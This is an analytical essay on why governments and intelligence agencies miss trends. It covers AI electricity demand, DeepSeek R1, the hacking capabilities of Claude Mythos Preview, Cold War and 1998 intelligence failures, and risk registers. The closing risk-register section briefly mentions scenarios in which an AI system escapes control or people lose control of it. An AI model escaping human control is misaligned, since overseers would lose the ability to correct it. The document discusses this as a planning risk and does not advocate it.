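Once an official body tracked AI directly, its forecasts did better. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises its member governments on energy, published its first global analysis of AI's electricity use in April 2025. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026) found that the world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025. This was 17% more than the year before, in line with the agency's projections, and use by AI-focused centres rose 50%. The agency expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of world demand. It thinks supply-chain shortages have made much faster growth before then less likely.

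Short-range forecasts of American electricity use still change considerably. In January 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA, 2026), the government's energy statistics office, forecast that national use would grow 1% that year and 3% in 2027. By October its forecasts were 2.2% for 2026 and 1.6% for 2027, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026). Politics can also change the forecasts. Semafor's *US power demand to hit new highs on data center buildout* (2026) reports that the EIA cut its outlook for Texas in August, a week after the governor imposed a moratorium on building data centres, which no extrapolation of compute would have included.

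### DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model anyone could download that reasoned through problems about as well as the best American model then on sale to the public. Langan Riekhof and Lin attribute Washington's shock to an assumption that China could not build competitive AI at scale.

DeepSeek had made much of its progress public. It previewed a reasoning model in November 2024. In late December it published a technical report on V3, the model R1 was built on, which gave the number and type of chips it had used.

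Langan Riekhof and Lin attribute much of the surprise to officials not talking often enough to researchers in universities and companies, who had a more accurate picture. They also see a failure of imagination among China watchers, who assumed that better AI needed the most advanced chips. American export controls had limited China's access to those chips, so Chinese engineers tailored their software closely to the hardware they could get. Programmers had known the technique for decades but had largely dropped it when computing power became cheap.

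These explanations call for different remedies. If researchers knew and officials did not, regular meetings between them would help. If the experts on China were themselves wrong about hardware, more meetings with them would have reinforced the mistake.

The evidence that researchers were not surprised is also weaker than it looks. Langan Riekhof and Lin rely on a discussion among Stanford faculty from 13 February, more than three weeks after the release, when it was easy to find the model unsurprising. They cite no researcher who predicted before January 2025 that a Chinese model would be this good by then.

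The stock market's reaction is even harder to explain mainly by thin contact with experts. On 27 January, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion of its market value. Investors had every reason to consult AI researchers and plenty of money to pay them, yet the model shocked them too. They may have been reacting mainly to its cost, since DeepSeek had put the price of V3's final training run at under $6 million, which raised doubts about future demand for chips. That would make their surprise different from Washington's. Even so, investors were surprised despite having the most access to experts.

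### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company decided against a general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software first.

Governments had been warned before Mythos that AI was getting better at hacking. Fox notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the International AI Safety Report, written for governments by a panel of experts, discussed AI cyberattacks in largely hypothetical terms in 2025. The 2026 edition described real incidents, including attacks in which state-level hackers let AI do part of the work by itself. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the AI policy think tank IAPS, points to sophisticated hacking by models throughout 2025 and a notable jump with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026,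 two months before Mythos.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had early access to Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported continued improvement on puzzles in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text, and significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. AISI called the model "a step up" in a field that was already improving rapidly. The journalist Quinn reported that AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

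Elsewhere the first official response was to look for someone who could check Anthropic's account. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, a law firm's commentary, describes governments as convinced they needed independent verification while experts argued over the danger. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction as "drama". Without measurements of its own, a government in that position is still at the first step when it needs to be at the last. Britain was better placed because AISI had run the same tests on earlier models since 2023.

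A forecaster who extended the trend in AI cyber capabilities would have expected models to improve, but not this quickly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index. Most of the tests measure how well a model writes exploits, meaning code that uses a known flaw to break into a system. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The forecaster would have expected a model as capable as Mythos Preview around November 2026, or as late as May 2027 at the far end of the interval. Losing seven months matters because companies need that time to repair their software.

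A forecaster in March 2026 could not have extended this trend line, because Epoch AI drew it later, using some tests that came out only after the early comparisons between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Many of the tests in those comparisons were close to saturated, so much of the difference between the models did not show in the scores. Some evaluators had also tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was about level with GPT-5.5, while Glasswing's members received a much stronger one.

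Mythos Preview's advantage over earlier models in finding flaws, as opposed to exploiting them, is unclear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. An official watching that number would have seen what looked like a sharp rise in capability. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models through Glasswing, and Epoch AI thinks earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. When the maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

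The commentator Zvi argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model fits the trend once its size is taken into account, and that the real break was that developers could build bigger models again. If so, a forecaster who tracked the size of coming models as well as past test scores could have predicted an earlier date. That would have required information about unreleased models, which companies don't usually publish.

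### Early action on chips and testing

Some parts of government acted before these surprises. On 7 October 2022, almost eight weeks before ChatGPT came out, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, citing China's military use of supercomputers and AI. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, the president's national security adviser, had argued that a lead of a couple of generations in such technologies was no longer enough and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible. The policy made sense only if compute was going to matter a great deal, which few people outside the field were forecasting at the time.

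The rule covered only chips that exceeded both a limit on computing speed and a limit on how fast they could exchange data with each other. Nvidia slowed the data exchange and sold China new versions, including the H800, until the government tightened the rule a year later. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. The controls were also based on the idea that access to the best hardware would decide who led, which is close to the assumption that Langan Riekhof and Lin blame for the shock of January 2025. Acting early on one trend may have made officials less alert to another, the gains engineers were getting from better software.

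Electricity planning did not reflect what the Commerce Department knew about compute. The growth that made AI chips worth controlling also implied growing demand for power, yet utilities' filings for that year contain the lowest figures in the table above. Twenty days after the chip rule, Martin presented the EIA's long-range projections to a committee that advises the Department of Energy (*Annual Energy Outlook 2022*, Martin 2022). She reminded its members that the figures were not predictions and predated several significant recent events.

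Britain moved later. In 2023 the government set up a taskforce on frontier AI. That November, around the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which took its present name in 2025. ChatGPT had been in the news for a year when the institute was founded, so this was more a quick response to a public event than an act of foresight. It was still valuable because ministers were paying for tests that would show when something like Mythos arrived, so they did not have to predict it in 2023. By April 2026 the institute had more than two years of results to compare Mythos with.

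### Ignorance and disagreement

People sometimes say a government missed a trend that its officials, or the experts they listened to, had examined and interpreted differently. In February 2025, the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* examined US data for signs of explosive growth in electricity demand and found none. Electricity use had fallen from 2022 to 2023, both nationally and in the commercial sector, which includes data centres.

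This was a fair reading of the past, but national totals were a poor way to detect growth in data centre demand. Data centres used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023, so growth of 18% in a year would add only about 0.8% to the total, and a mild winter can hide an increase that small. The American Public Power Association (2026) cites EIA figures that show total electricity use growing 2.1% a year over the last five years, after 15 years of almost no growth.

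Utilities also have good reasons to doubt a trend. Their customers may end up paying for power stations and lines that nobody uses. The IEA points out that data centres often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first and fill up with servers gradually. A planner who knew all about the compute trend in 2022 could sensibly have refused to build anything because of it. But a planner has to consider a trend before rejecting it, and forecasts with no entry for AI contain no evidence that anyone did, so most utilities probably missed the trend in 2022.

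The error over DeepSeek looks more like a bad judgement than an oversight, because the officials who wrote the chip controls had thought hard about Chinese AI and decided that hardware would hold it back. Zvi says of Mythos that people "were warned, but refused to believe". That may be true of some governments, but not of Britain's, whose testers had been following the trend for years.

These cases would be easier to tell apart if officials wrote down why they discounted a trend. The EIA does this in part by publishing side cases alongside its main projection. These show how the result changes under different assumptions, such as faster economic growth. If the 2022 outlook had included a side case for AI, readers could now see whether the office had considered the possibility and how much weight it gave it.

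## Why analysts discount a trend they can see

The CIA wrote down why it expected the Soviet Union to be slow in building an atomic bomb, so historians can trace the mistake through its memos. In July 1948 the agency's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, sent President Truman a memo headed *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, which said a first Soviet bomb was "remotely possible" by mid-1950 at the earliest and most probable by mid-1953. The Soviets exploded one on 29 August 1949.

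Later accounts disagree about the size of the error. Langan Riekhof and Lin cite this memo to say that the test came at least five years early, but its dates don't support that figure. The test came nearly four years before the date Hillenkoetter considered most likely. Anyone who had planned for his earliest date would have been wrong by about ten months.

### The uranium assumption

The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) was responsible for the government's best judgement of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces its forecasts from October 1946, when it expected a bomb some time between 1950 and 1953. Over the next two years, as its analysts learned more, they leaned towards mid-1953, so their forecasts became more precise but less accurate. They last repeated that date five days before the Soviet test.

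Analysts expected a late Soviet bomb because they thought the Soviets were short of uranium. Prewar geological surveys showed little high-grade ore in the Soviet Union, and the Americans and British had bought up the foreign supply. Then, in the winter of 1946–47, a chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that a plant there was sending 30 tons of distilled calcium a month to the Soviet Union. American factories made 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. The only use for that much calcium of that purity was to separate uranium metal from its ore. Wartime aerial photographs supported the engineer's production figures, and shipping papers showed three rail cars of calcium leaving for a known uranium works.

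That much calcium could yield up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. ORE's analysts calculated that this suggested two large plutonium reactors. In June 1947 they nevertheless concluded that the project could not be that big, because they assumed the Soviets did not have enough ore to supply it. They should have used the evidence to test that assumption.

A year later they learned that the assumption was wrong. Hillenkoetter told Truman in his memo that earlier estimates of Soviet uranium had been too low. He raised the number of bombs the Soviets might build and gave an earliest date some months sooner than in his previous report. But he still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date, and he wrote that nothing he had received since December required him to change the argument.

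Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, argued in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) that people form a picture of a situation quickly and then fit new information into it. He illustrated this with a row of drawings in which a man's face changes by small steps into the figure of a woman. Viewers who start at the man's end keep seeing a man well past the middle. Heuer thought this was why analysts often miss gradual change, and why a newcomer may notice what an experienced specialist has overlooked.

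An assumption can even lead analysts to read contrary evidence as support. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), describes the CIA's work on Iran before the 1979 revolution. Analysts believed the shah would crack down hard if his rule were in real danger, so when he held back, they took his restraint as a sign that he was safe. Hardly anything short of his fall could have shown them they were wrong.

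The uranium assumption had some basis. Soviet ore often contained only 1% or 2% uranium, and Britain's intelligence chiefs, who reasoned the same way, expected a Soviet bomb by January 1951. But the analysts had also based their timetable on the American bomb project, without allowing for the advantages of going second. The Soviets had spies in the American project, captured German scientists, and an official American account of the work published in 1945. They also knew that a bomb would work. American officials made a similar assumption about Chinese AI before DeepSeek's R1.

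### Public promises and private assurances

Steury suggests that the analysts' training also played a part. Most were scientists used to hard data and may have been uneasy with reports from secret sources. Critics usually accuse intelligence services of the opposite fault, preferring secrets to public information. India's nuclear tests of May 1998 fit that criticism better.

The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party, took office in March after promising in its election manifesto to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". On 13 April the CIA finished a paper on the new government's prospects that hardly mentioned the nuclear question and suggested that no change of policy was imminent (Richelson, 2006, *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*). India carried out the first tests four weeks later.

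Before India's 1998 nuclear tests, Indian leaders told American officials that they were reviewing their security policy and were unlikely to act hastily. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998) adds that they told few people about the plan and worked hard to hide the preparations from satellites. The United States had spotted earlier preparations in 1995 and protested, which may have taught the Indians what American satellites could see.

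The CIA's director asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, to find out what had gone wrong. His report remains secret, but he described the findings at a press conference. He said that both intelligence and policy officials had assumed the BJP would behave like American politicians and drop a campaign promise once it understood the consequences. He also found that the agencies collected far more satellite imagery than their staff could examine, and that hostile "rogue" states took priority over countries like India. No one below the top of the CIA had the authority to make the agencies coordinate their collection. When asked how much of this was an American failure and how much was an Indian success at secrecy, he answered "about equal". He doubted that a warning would have stopped the tests.

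India's past behaviour supported the assumption about the BJP. India had come close to testing several times since its first nuclear explosion in 1974 and had pulled back each time, so an analyst who extrapolated from that record would have forecast no test. Every major Indian party wanted to keep the nuclear option open, so a pledge to do so did not stand out much. Best quotes an academic expert who predicted in *Foreign Affairs* that the BJP was unlikely to go openly nuclear. Jeremiah recommended re-examining the settled view whenever something large changes, such as the party in power.

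In 1947 analysts trusted published geology over a well-placed source, and in 1998 they trusted diplomats' assurances and satellite pictures over a published promise. In each case they trusted the evidence that supported what they already expected. A simple preference for secrets can't explain both choices.

### Consensus, daily work and the lone false alarm

The intelligence offices of the State Department, the Army and the Air Force had examined and agreed with the July 1948 estimate, as had the Atomic Energy Commission. When five organisations must accept a text, they tend to settle on a date that none of them will object to, and outlying views drop out before the reader sees them. Steury names no one who argued for 1949, so it is unclear whether ORE left out a dissenting view in drafting or there never was one. There may have been dissenters in 1998. Jeremiah's team found "sporadic evidence"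 of people who had looked at India differently, but the agencies' reports gave officials no indication of a coming test.

In *Improving CIA Analytic Performance* (Davis, 2002), a review of the agency's post-mortems of the 1990s, Jack Davis, who had worked there since 1956, observes that analysts struggle to weigh contrary information once their office has agreed on a judgement and reported it often. Douglas MacEachin, a former head of the CIA's analysts, complained of a "predictions sweepstake" in which analysts competed to control the main conclusion. In 1999 the agency's inspector general asked for fuller reporting of sound minority views, which suggests that too few were reaching readers.

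Daily reporting also leaves analysts little time for slow trends. ORE wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them on the Soviet bomb. The Berlin blockade and the Italian elections seemed more pressing. By 1998 one analyst was regularly assigned to the Indian nuclear problem. Jeremiah later put ten on it for about five days, and they pieced together signs that might have raised the alarm, though they already knew what had happened. *Strategic Warning* (Davis, 2003) describes how budget cuts in the 1990s seemed to fall harder on long-range work than on current reporting. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the agencies moved still more analysts to immediate threats.

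Speaking up also carries a personal risk. Davis says analysts take the blame for failing to warn if they are too cautious and for "crying wolf" if they are too bold. The second risk is greater for an individual, because colleagues share the blame for a missed event, while whoever raises a false alarm takes the blame alone. After the Indian tests, the State Department's intelligence chief told a reporter, "We were all wrong", and Jeremiah recommended no punishments. ORE's critics put missing the Soviet bomb first among the specific reasons for abolishing it in 1950, but that penalty fell on the office as a whole.

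This is testimony and inference, and Davis does not count how many analysts suffered for a false alarm. He notes that the CIA also kept no tally of its successful warnings. A manager would therefore have had little basis for telling a dissenter who was usually right from a habitual alarmist.

### Why steady doubling looks absurd

Even an analyst free of these pressures may find a steadily doubling quantity hard to believe. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people short series of numbers or graphs and asked them to continue each one by intuition. It was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience of growth processes improved the answers.

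*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) gives a typical series. An index stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, multiplying by about 2.7 each year. Five years later it will be 22,026, which Timmers and Wagenaar remark that many readers find hard to believe. People continue such a series at a constant rate, but the rate is far too low. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) reports a model from the earlier experiments. It implies that a typical participant would continue this series at roughly 20% a year and reach about 400. As the paper's title indicates, a longer run of past data does not help.

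The oldest results deserve some caution, since Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls one much-cited early study "seriously flawed". But newer experiments have also found that people underestimate exponential growth. In *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021), Schonger and Sele asked people how far a disease would spread. The correct answer to one question was about a million cases. Among participants told that cases were growing by 26% a day, 90% showed the bias, and the median answer was 15,000. Among those told that cases were doubling every three days, which is the same rate, 67% showed the bias, and the median was 256,000.

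Participants did even worse when they had to estimate how many cases a slower spread would avoid. The bias appeared in 94% of them when the spread was given as a growth rate and 87% when it was given as a doubling time. Knowing about the error doesn't prevent it. In a related experiment, *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, more than 80% of participants thought other people would guess too low, but they still made the same mistake themselves.

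Correcting the error can change what people want done. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans, run in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did.

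In the second study, the researchers gave some randomly chosen participants three sentences to read, warning them of the mistake and telling them that cases were doubling every three days. These participants judged the growth more accurately and supported social distancing more than the others did. In the third study, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then predicted the number 15 days ahead. Some had to make the prediction in three-day steps, one for each doubling. Their final predictions were 173% higher than the others', and they were also more willing to support distancing and a lockdown.

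The evidence that opinions changed is weaker than the evidence that estimates changed. Chance alone would produce differences in support as large as those Lammers and colleagues found about once in 50 tries in the second study and once in 40 in the third. German researchers later reported, in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti-Corona Measures*, that teaching people about the bias again raised approval of such measures.

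Analysts can calculate a trend instead of guessing, so the bias probably affects them afterwards, when the calculated figure looks absurd and someone lowers it. An analyst in 2022 could have forecast a gigawatt training run, but the figure would probably have met the same reaction. None of these experiments tested professional analysts on this, but Wagenaar and Sagaria's finding about experience gives little reason to think they are immune.

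### What improves accuracy

Post-mortems alone have changed little. After India's first nuclear explosion in 1974, which also surprised the United States, a review blamed the subject's low priority and poor communication between agencies. Another review two years later, *Nuclear Proliferation and the Intelligence Community* (1976), shows that the first review's recommendations had little effect. Richelson finds the 1974 and 1998 diagnoses "strikingly similar".

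Analysts had thought Iraq was unlikely to invade Kuwait in 1990 because they assumed it needed years to recover from its war with Iran. After the invasion, MacEachin told analysts to name the few assumptions on which a forecast depends and to list signposts, which are early signs that the forecast needs revising. This became official doctrine at the CIA, but the Indian failure followed within a few years. ORE had also stated its assumptions clearly in the 1940s, but it had no rule that a forecast must change when its main assumption does.

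The reviews that followed the Indian tests led the CIA to expand what it calls alternative analysis. This includes red teams, who act out an adversary's reasoning, and devil's advocates, who argue against a view their colleagues hold strongly. Davis lists the new training and the wider use of these techniques, but this doesn't show that analysts' judgements improved. By 2003 he was reporting that some people saw the work as analysis for its own sake, "largely ignored by policy clients". Jeremiah had anticipated another weakness. He said that some analysts would insist they had considered the alternatives on India, but that they had reached the same answer as they had for a decade.

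Role-played dissent may be a poor substitute for real disagreement. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found that laboratory groups with a member who truly disagreed produced more and better ideas than groups in which someone had been told to object. If that holds for intelligence work, hiring an analyst who believes in the trend will do more than appointing one to argue for it.

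Pressing analysts to consider alarming possibilities can catch missed threats, but it will also produce false ones. In 1998 a commission under Donald Rumsfeld told analysts to work out the implications of any threatening route to a missile that they could not rule out. Four years later, US intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Iraq still had programmes for weapons of mass destruction, though that error had many causes.

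Heuer's remedy, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), is the best known of the structured techniques and one of the few that researchers have tested. The analyst lists all the plausible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each piece is consistent with each explanation. Evidence that fits every explanation doesn't help the analyst choose between them. The analyst keeps the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more in its favour. If analysts had used the method on Bitterfeld, it would probably have drawn their attention to the calcium, which was hard to reconcile with a small Soviet programme.

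*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analysis* (Lehner and colleagues, 2008) tested ACH on professionals and found that it reduced the habit of favouring an initial belief, but only among people with no experience of intelligence analysis. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts newly trained in ACH with untrained analysts from the same cohort, using a task with known correct probabilities. The trained analysts were better at recognising useful information, but the untrained ones were slightly more accurate. The task was artificial, and ACH does leave a record that others can check. Still, the two studies give no reason to believe that filling in the table makes an experienced analyst more accurate.

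Many analysts had given probabilities that did not add up to 100%. When the same researchers corrected this arithmetically and then averaged the analysts' answers, the average error fell by 61%. Averaging also avoids a fault of joint drafting, because an outlying estimate still affects the result and nobody has to persuade the analyst who gave it to change it.

*Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports against events. The analysts were very good at distinguishing what would happen from what would not, and senior analysts did better than junior ones. Their main fault was underconfidence, as events they called likely happened more often than their probabilities implied. They were more underconfident on the subjects that mattered most to policy. This would be consistent with fear of blame for a false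 alarm, though the study can't show that fear was the reason. The researchers removed much of the error by shifting the probabilities towards 0% or 100%.

This record is better than the famous failures suggest, because scholars study the failures and most correct forecasts attract no attention. Most intelligence offices have no comparable figures.

The largest trials of scored forecasting began in 2011, when IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, started a four-year tournament on world events. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities, which the organisers graded using the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014),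 by Mellers and colleagues, who helped run the winning team, found that training, working in teams and grouping the best forecasters together each improved accuracy. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), by Chang and colleagues, found that less than an hour's training in probability improved accuracy by 6% to 11%.

Those gains are modest but measured, which is more than anyone has shown for devil's advocates. It is less certain whether they would carry over to technology trends. Most of the tournament's questions closed within a year, and forecasters with strong records on world events later did worse than AI experts at predicting AI progress. Scores also cover only the questions that someone has asked. If the CIA had required a probability for an Indian nuclear test within the year, its analysts would at least have had to weigh the BJP's manifesto against India's past restraint.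 Their paper of 13 April 1998 barely raised the subject.

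## How a forecast is turned into a warning someone can act on

If the CIA had put the chance of an Indian nuclear test in the spring of 1998 at 15%, the president's advisers would still have had to work out what to do about it. Sarma and colleagues think officials have underused forecasts partly because they can't tell from a bare figure, such as a 20% chance of some event, whether their own choices would change it. They recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate how events would turn out under different policies.

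To act on a forecast, the reader also needs to know which decision is theirs to make, what the options cost, how long each takes and when it will be too late to choose it. "The largest training run will draw 1.2 to 2.7 GW in early 2028" is a forecast. It becomes a warning when someone tells the energy minister that new power lines take years to build, that surveying routes now would cost little and save a year, and that the money must go into this autumn's budget.

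*The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor 2024), a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, divides warning into four functions. Exploratory warning scans widely for new dangers and sorts them, so that leaders can decide what to plan for and fund. Transition warning tracks one known danger against a list of indicators, so that leaders know when to start carrying out a plan. Dynamic warning supplies fast, detailed information in a crisis. Explicit warning accompanies the other three and means giving the message to a particular person who can act on it. For AI's electricity demand, an exploratory warning in 2022 would have been that training runs were heading for a gigawatt. A transition warning would have come from checking building sites and grid applications every few months.

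In Proctor's view, an office that publishes a routine report and hopes the right person notices has not given an explicit warning. A warning sentence added to the last paragraph is usually there to protect the office from later blame. Proctor also wants analysts to prompt a decision without recommending an outcome. They can set out options, costs and deadlines, as long as they leave the choice to the minister. The scheme draws on the literature and consultations with practitioners, so it is a sensible way to divide the work, but there is no evidence yet that agencies using it warn better.

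Early in a transition, leaders have many options but the evidence is ambiguous. By the time analysts are confident, few options remain. If Dahl is right that only precise warnings get action, early warnings are mostly wasted. But a vague early warning can still justify a small step.

### When a small chance is enough

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for this, known as the cost-loss rule. Suppose an action costs C and would prevent a loss L, and the chance of the loss is p. Acting costs C whatever happens. Doing nothing costs p × L on average. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when

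p > C/L

The ratio C/L is the break-even probability. If the action prevents only part of the loss, L is the part it prevents.

Suppose analysts tell a minister that there is a 10% chance that AI data centres will overload a region's grid within five years, which would cost the economy £2 billion. One option is to survey sites, draft permits and reserve some equipment, which would let the region respond faster and avoid a quarter of the loss. The other is to build a power station and new lines now, which would avoid all of it.

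| | Cost | Loss prevented | Break-even probability | Worth doing at 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, permits, equipment | £20 million | £500 million | 4% | Yes |
| Power station and lines | £600 million | £2 billion | 30% | No |

The table shows that the minister should prepare but not build. Neither decision would change if the true chance were 6% or 25%, so forecasters who disagree by a factor of four can still agree on what to do this year. More precision matters only when the estimate is near 4% or 30%.

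The rule assumes that the minister cares only about average costs and can put a price on the loss. A government facing a loss it could not recover from should act at a lower probability than C/L. The rule also assumes that the minister must act now or never, but ministers can usually wait for more evidence. Waiting is reasonable for the power station as long as it could still be ready in time, and the surveys help with that.

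### False alarms, and warnings that worked

A minister who follows this rule will usually prepare for something that doesn't happen, because nine out of ten accurate 10% warnings come to nothing. If the minister received 20 such warnings about unrelated dangers and prepared each time, the preparations would cost £400 million and prevent £1 billion of losses on average. But on average only two of the dangers would materialise, and there is a 12% chance that none would, so a unit could look alarmist even if all its probabilities were right.

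Most research on whether people stop listening after false alarms is about weather warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and estimated 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor and colleagues, 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. But people's impressions of how often the alarms were false did not match the real rate, so it is unclear whether lost trust was the reason. *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998) found that false alarms had little influence on whether residents of the Carolinas evacuated for hurricanes.

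*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment closer to the minister's problem. Participants decided night after night whether to pay for salting a town's roads or risk a larger penalty if the roads froze. They followed advice less often when it had produced more false alarms. Slightly reducing the false alarms made no significant difference, but giving participants the probability of freezing led them to follow the advice more often and make better decisions. This suggests that a warning should state the odds, so that a reader told of a one-in-ten chance expects nothing to happen nine times in ten.

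None of these people were ministers, but Proctor thinks too many warnings desensitise decision-makers too, and gives the example of a country whose economy has been "one month away from collapse for the past three years". This is plausible, but it rests on practitioners' experience, and no one has measured it as the tornado researchers did.

The military theorist Michael Handel pointed out that a correct warning can look mistaken because a country acted on it. If the country mobilises, the enemy may call off the planned attack. Israel partly mobilised in the spring of 1973 after signs that Egypt would attack, and no attack came. Historians still disagree about whether the mobilisation had anything to do with it. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) describes how, before attacking in October, Egypt held repeated exercises near the border that led Israeli analysts to expect troops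 to gather and then go home.

*Myth of the AI Oracle* (Brenner, 2026) applies another of Handel's paradoxes to Pearl Harbor: "The greater the risk, the less likely it seems to be". An attack that looks too dangerous to attempt catches its victim unprepared, which makes it less dangerous for the attacker. This paradox depends on an opponent who thinks strategically, so it has little bearing on technology trends.

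Warnings about technology can also be self-defeating. Before 2000, governments and companies spent heavily repairing software that could not handle the new date. Little went wrong, and some people concluded that the danger was a hoax. Places that spent far less also had few failures, so some of the spending was probably unnecessary, although those places also benefited from software that others had repaired. This kind of comparison is the best available check on a heeded warning, and it works better if the people giving the warning have written down in advance what they expect to happen with and without action.

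### Words for probability

Stating the odds helps only if the reader understands them as the writer meant them. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office, gave an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, which startled a State Department official who had taken the phrase to mean something much less likely. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

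Readers can misinterpret probability phrases even when there is an agreed scale. Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*, tested the phrases that the UN's climate panel uses, each of which has an official numerical meaning. Readers in 24 countries took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their interpretations were more accurate when the numerical meaning appeared next to the phrase.

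This error can change a decision. American intelligence agencies define "very unlikely" as 5% to 20%. A minister who reads it as 30% might build the power station in the example above, which isn't worth building even at 20%. The range is also too wide for some decisions, since a measure that breaks even at 12% is worth taking at 20% but not at 5%. Analysts also cause confusion when they state their confidence separately from the probability. Copple notes that people outside the intelligence agencies often don't understand the difference between moderate and high confidence.

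### What a risk register leaves out

The British government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it, the National Risk Register, which scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that this method screens out the dangers of advanced AI because the assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and any risk that officials expect to occur less than once in 100,000 years.

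The two-year horizon no longer applies to many risks. It covered the whole assessment in 2021, according to the House of Lords committee report *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* sets two years for malicious risks, such as cyberattacks, because these change quickly, and five years for everything else. An AI system that escaped control without anyone intending it would presumably fall under the longer period. Two years is still too short when the response takes longer, as building power lines or passing laws can.

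The guide's account of the method does not include a 1-in-100,000-year floor. The lowest likelihood score covers any chance below 0.2% within the assessment period. An event expected once in 100,000 years has a 0.005% chance of happening in five years, 40 times below the top of that band. The classified assessment may have an unpublished floor, but Mengesha and colleagues cite forecasts that put severe AI risks well above 1 in 100,000 years, so a floor at that level would not exclude them.

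The register's division between acute and chronic risks matters more. The register scores acute risks, which are sudden events such as floods or terrorist attacks. Chronic risks weaken a country over years, and the government counts AI among them. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) assesses 26 chronic risks separately from the register. In February 2026, a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. The minister Dan Jarvis replied, in the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the register already referred to AI's challenges as a chronic risk. The next edition came out in July, and the guide lists no such scenario among the additions.

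A trend in AI capability is chronic by this definition, but its consequences may be sudden. The government partly allows for this by requiring the departments responsible for acute risks to show how chronic risks could worsen them. The guide notes, for instance, that AI makes cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. The requirement covers dangers already on the list, but not those that only AI could cause.

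Officials also score a single version of each risk, the "reasonable worst case", which leaves out highly unlikely extremes. They estimate its likelihood partly from historical data, which mostly don't exist for a new technology. The resulting chart shows the likelihood and size of the loss but not the cost of preventing it, so a minister cannot tell from a risk's position on the chart whether to act.

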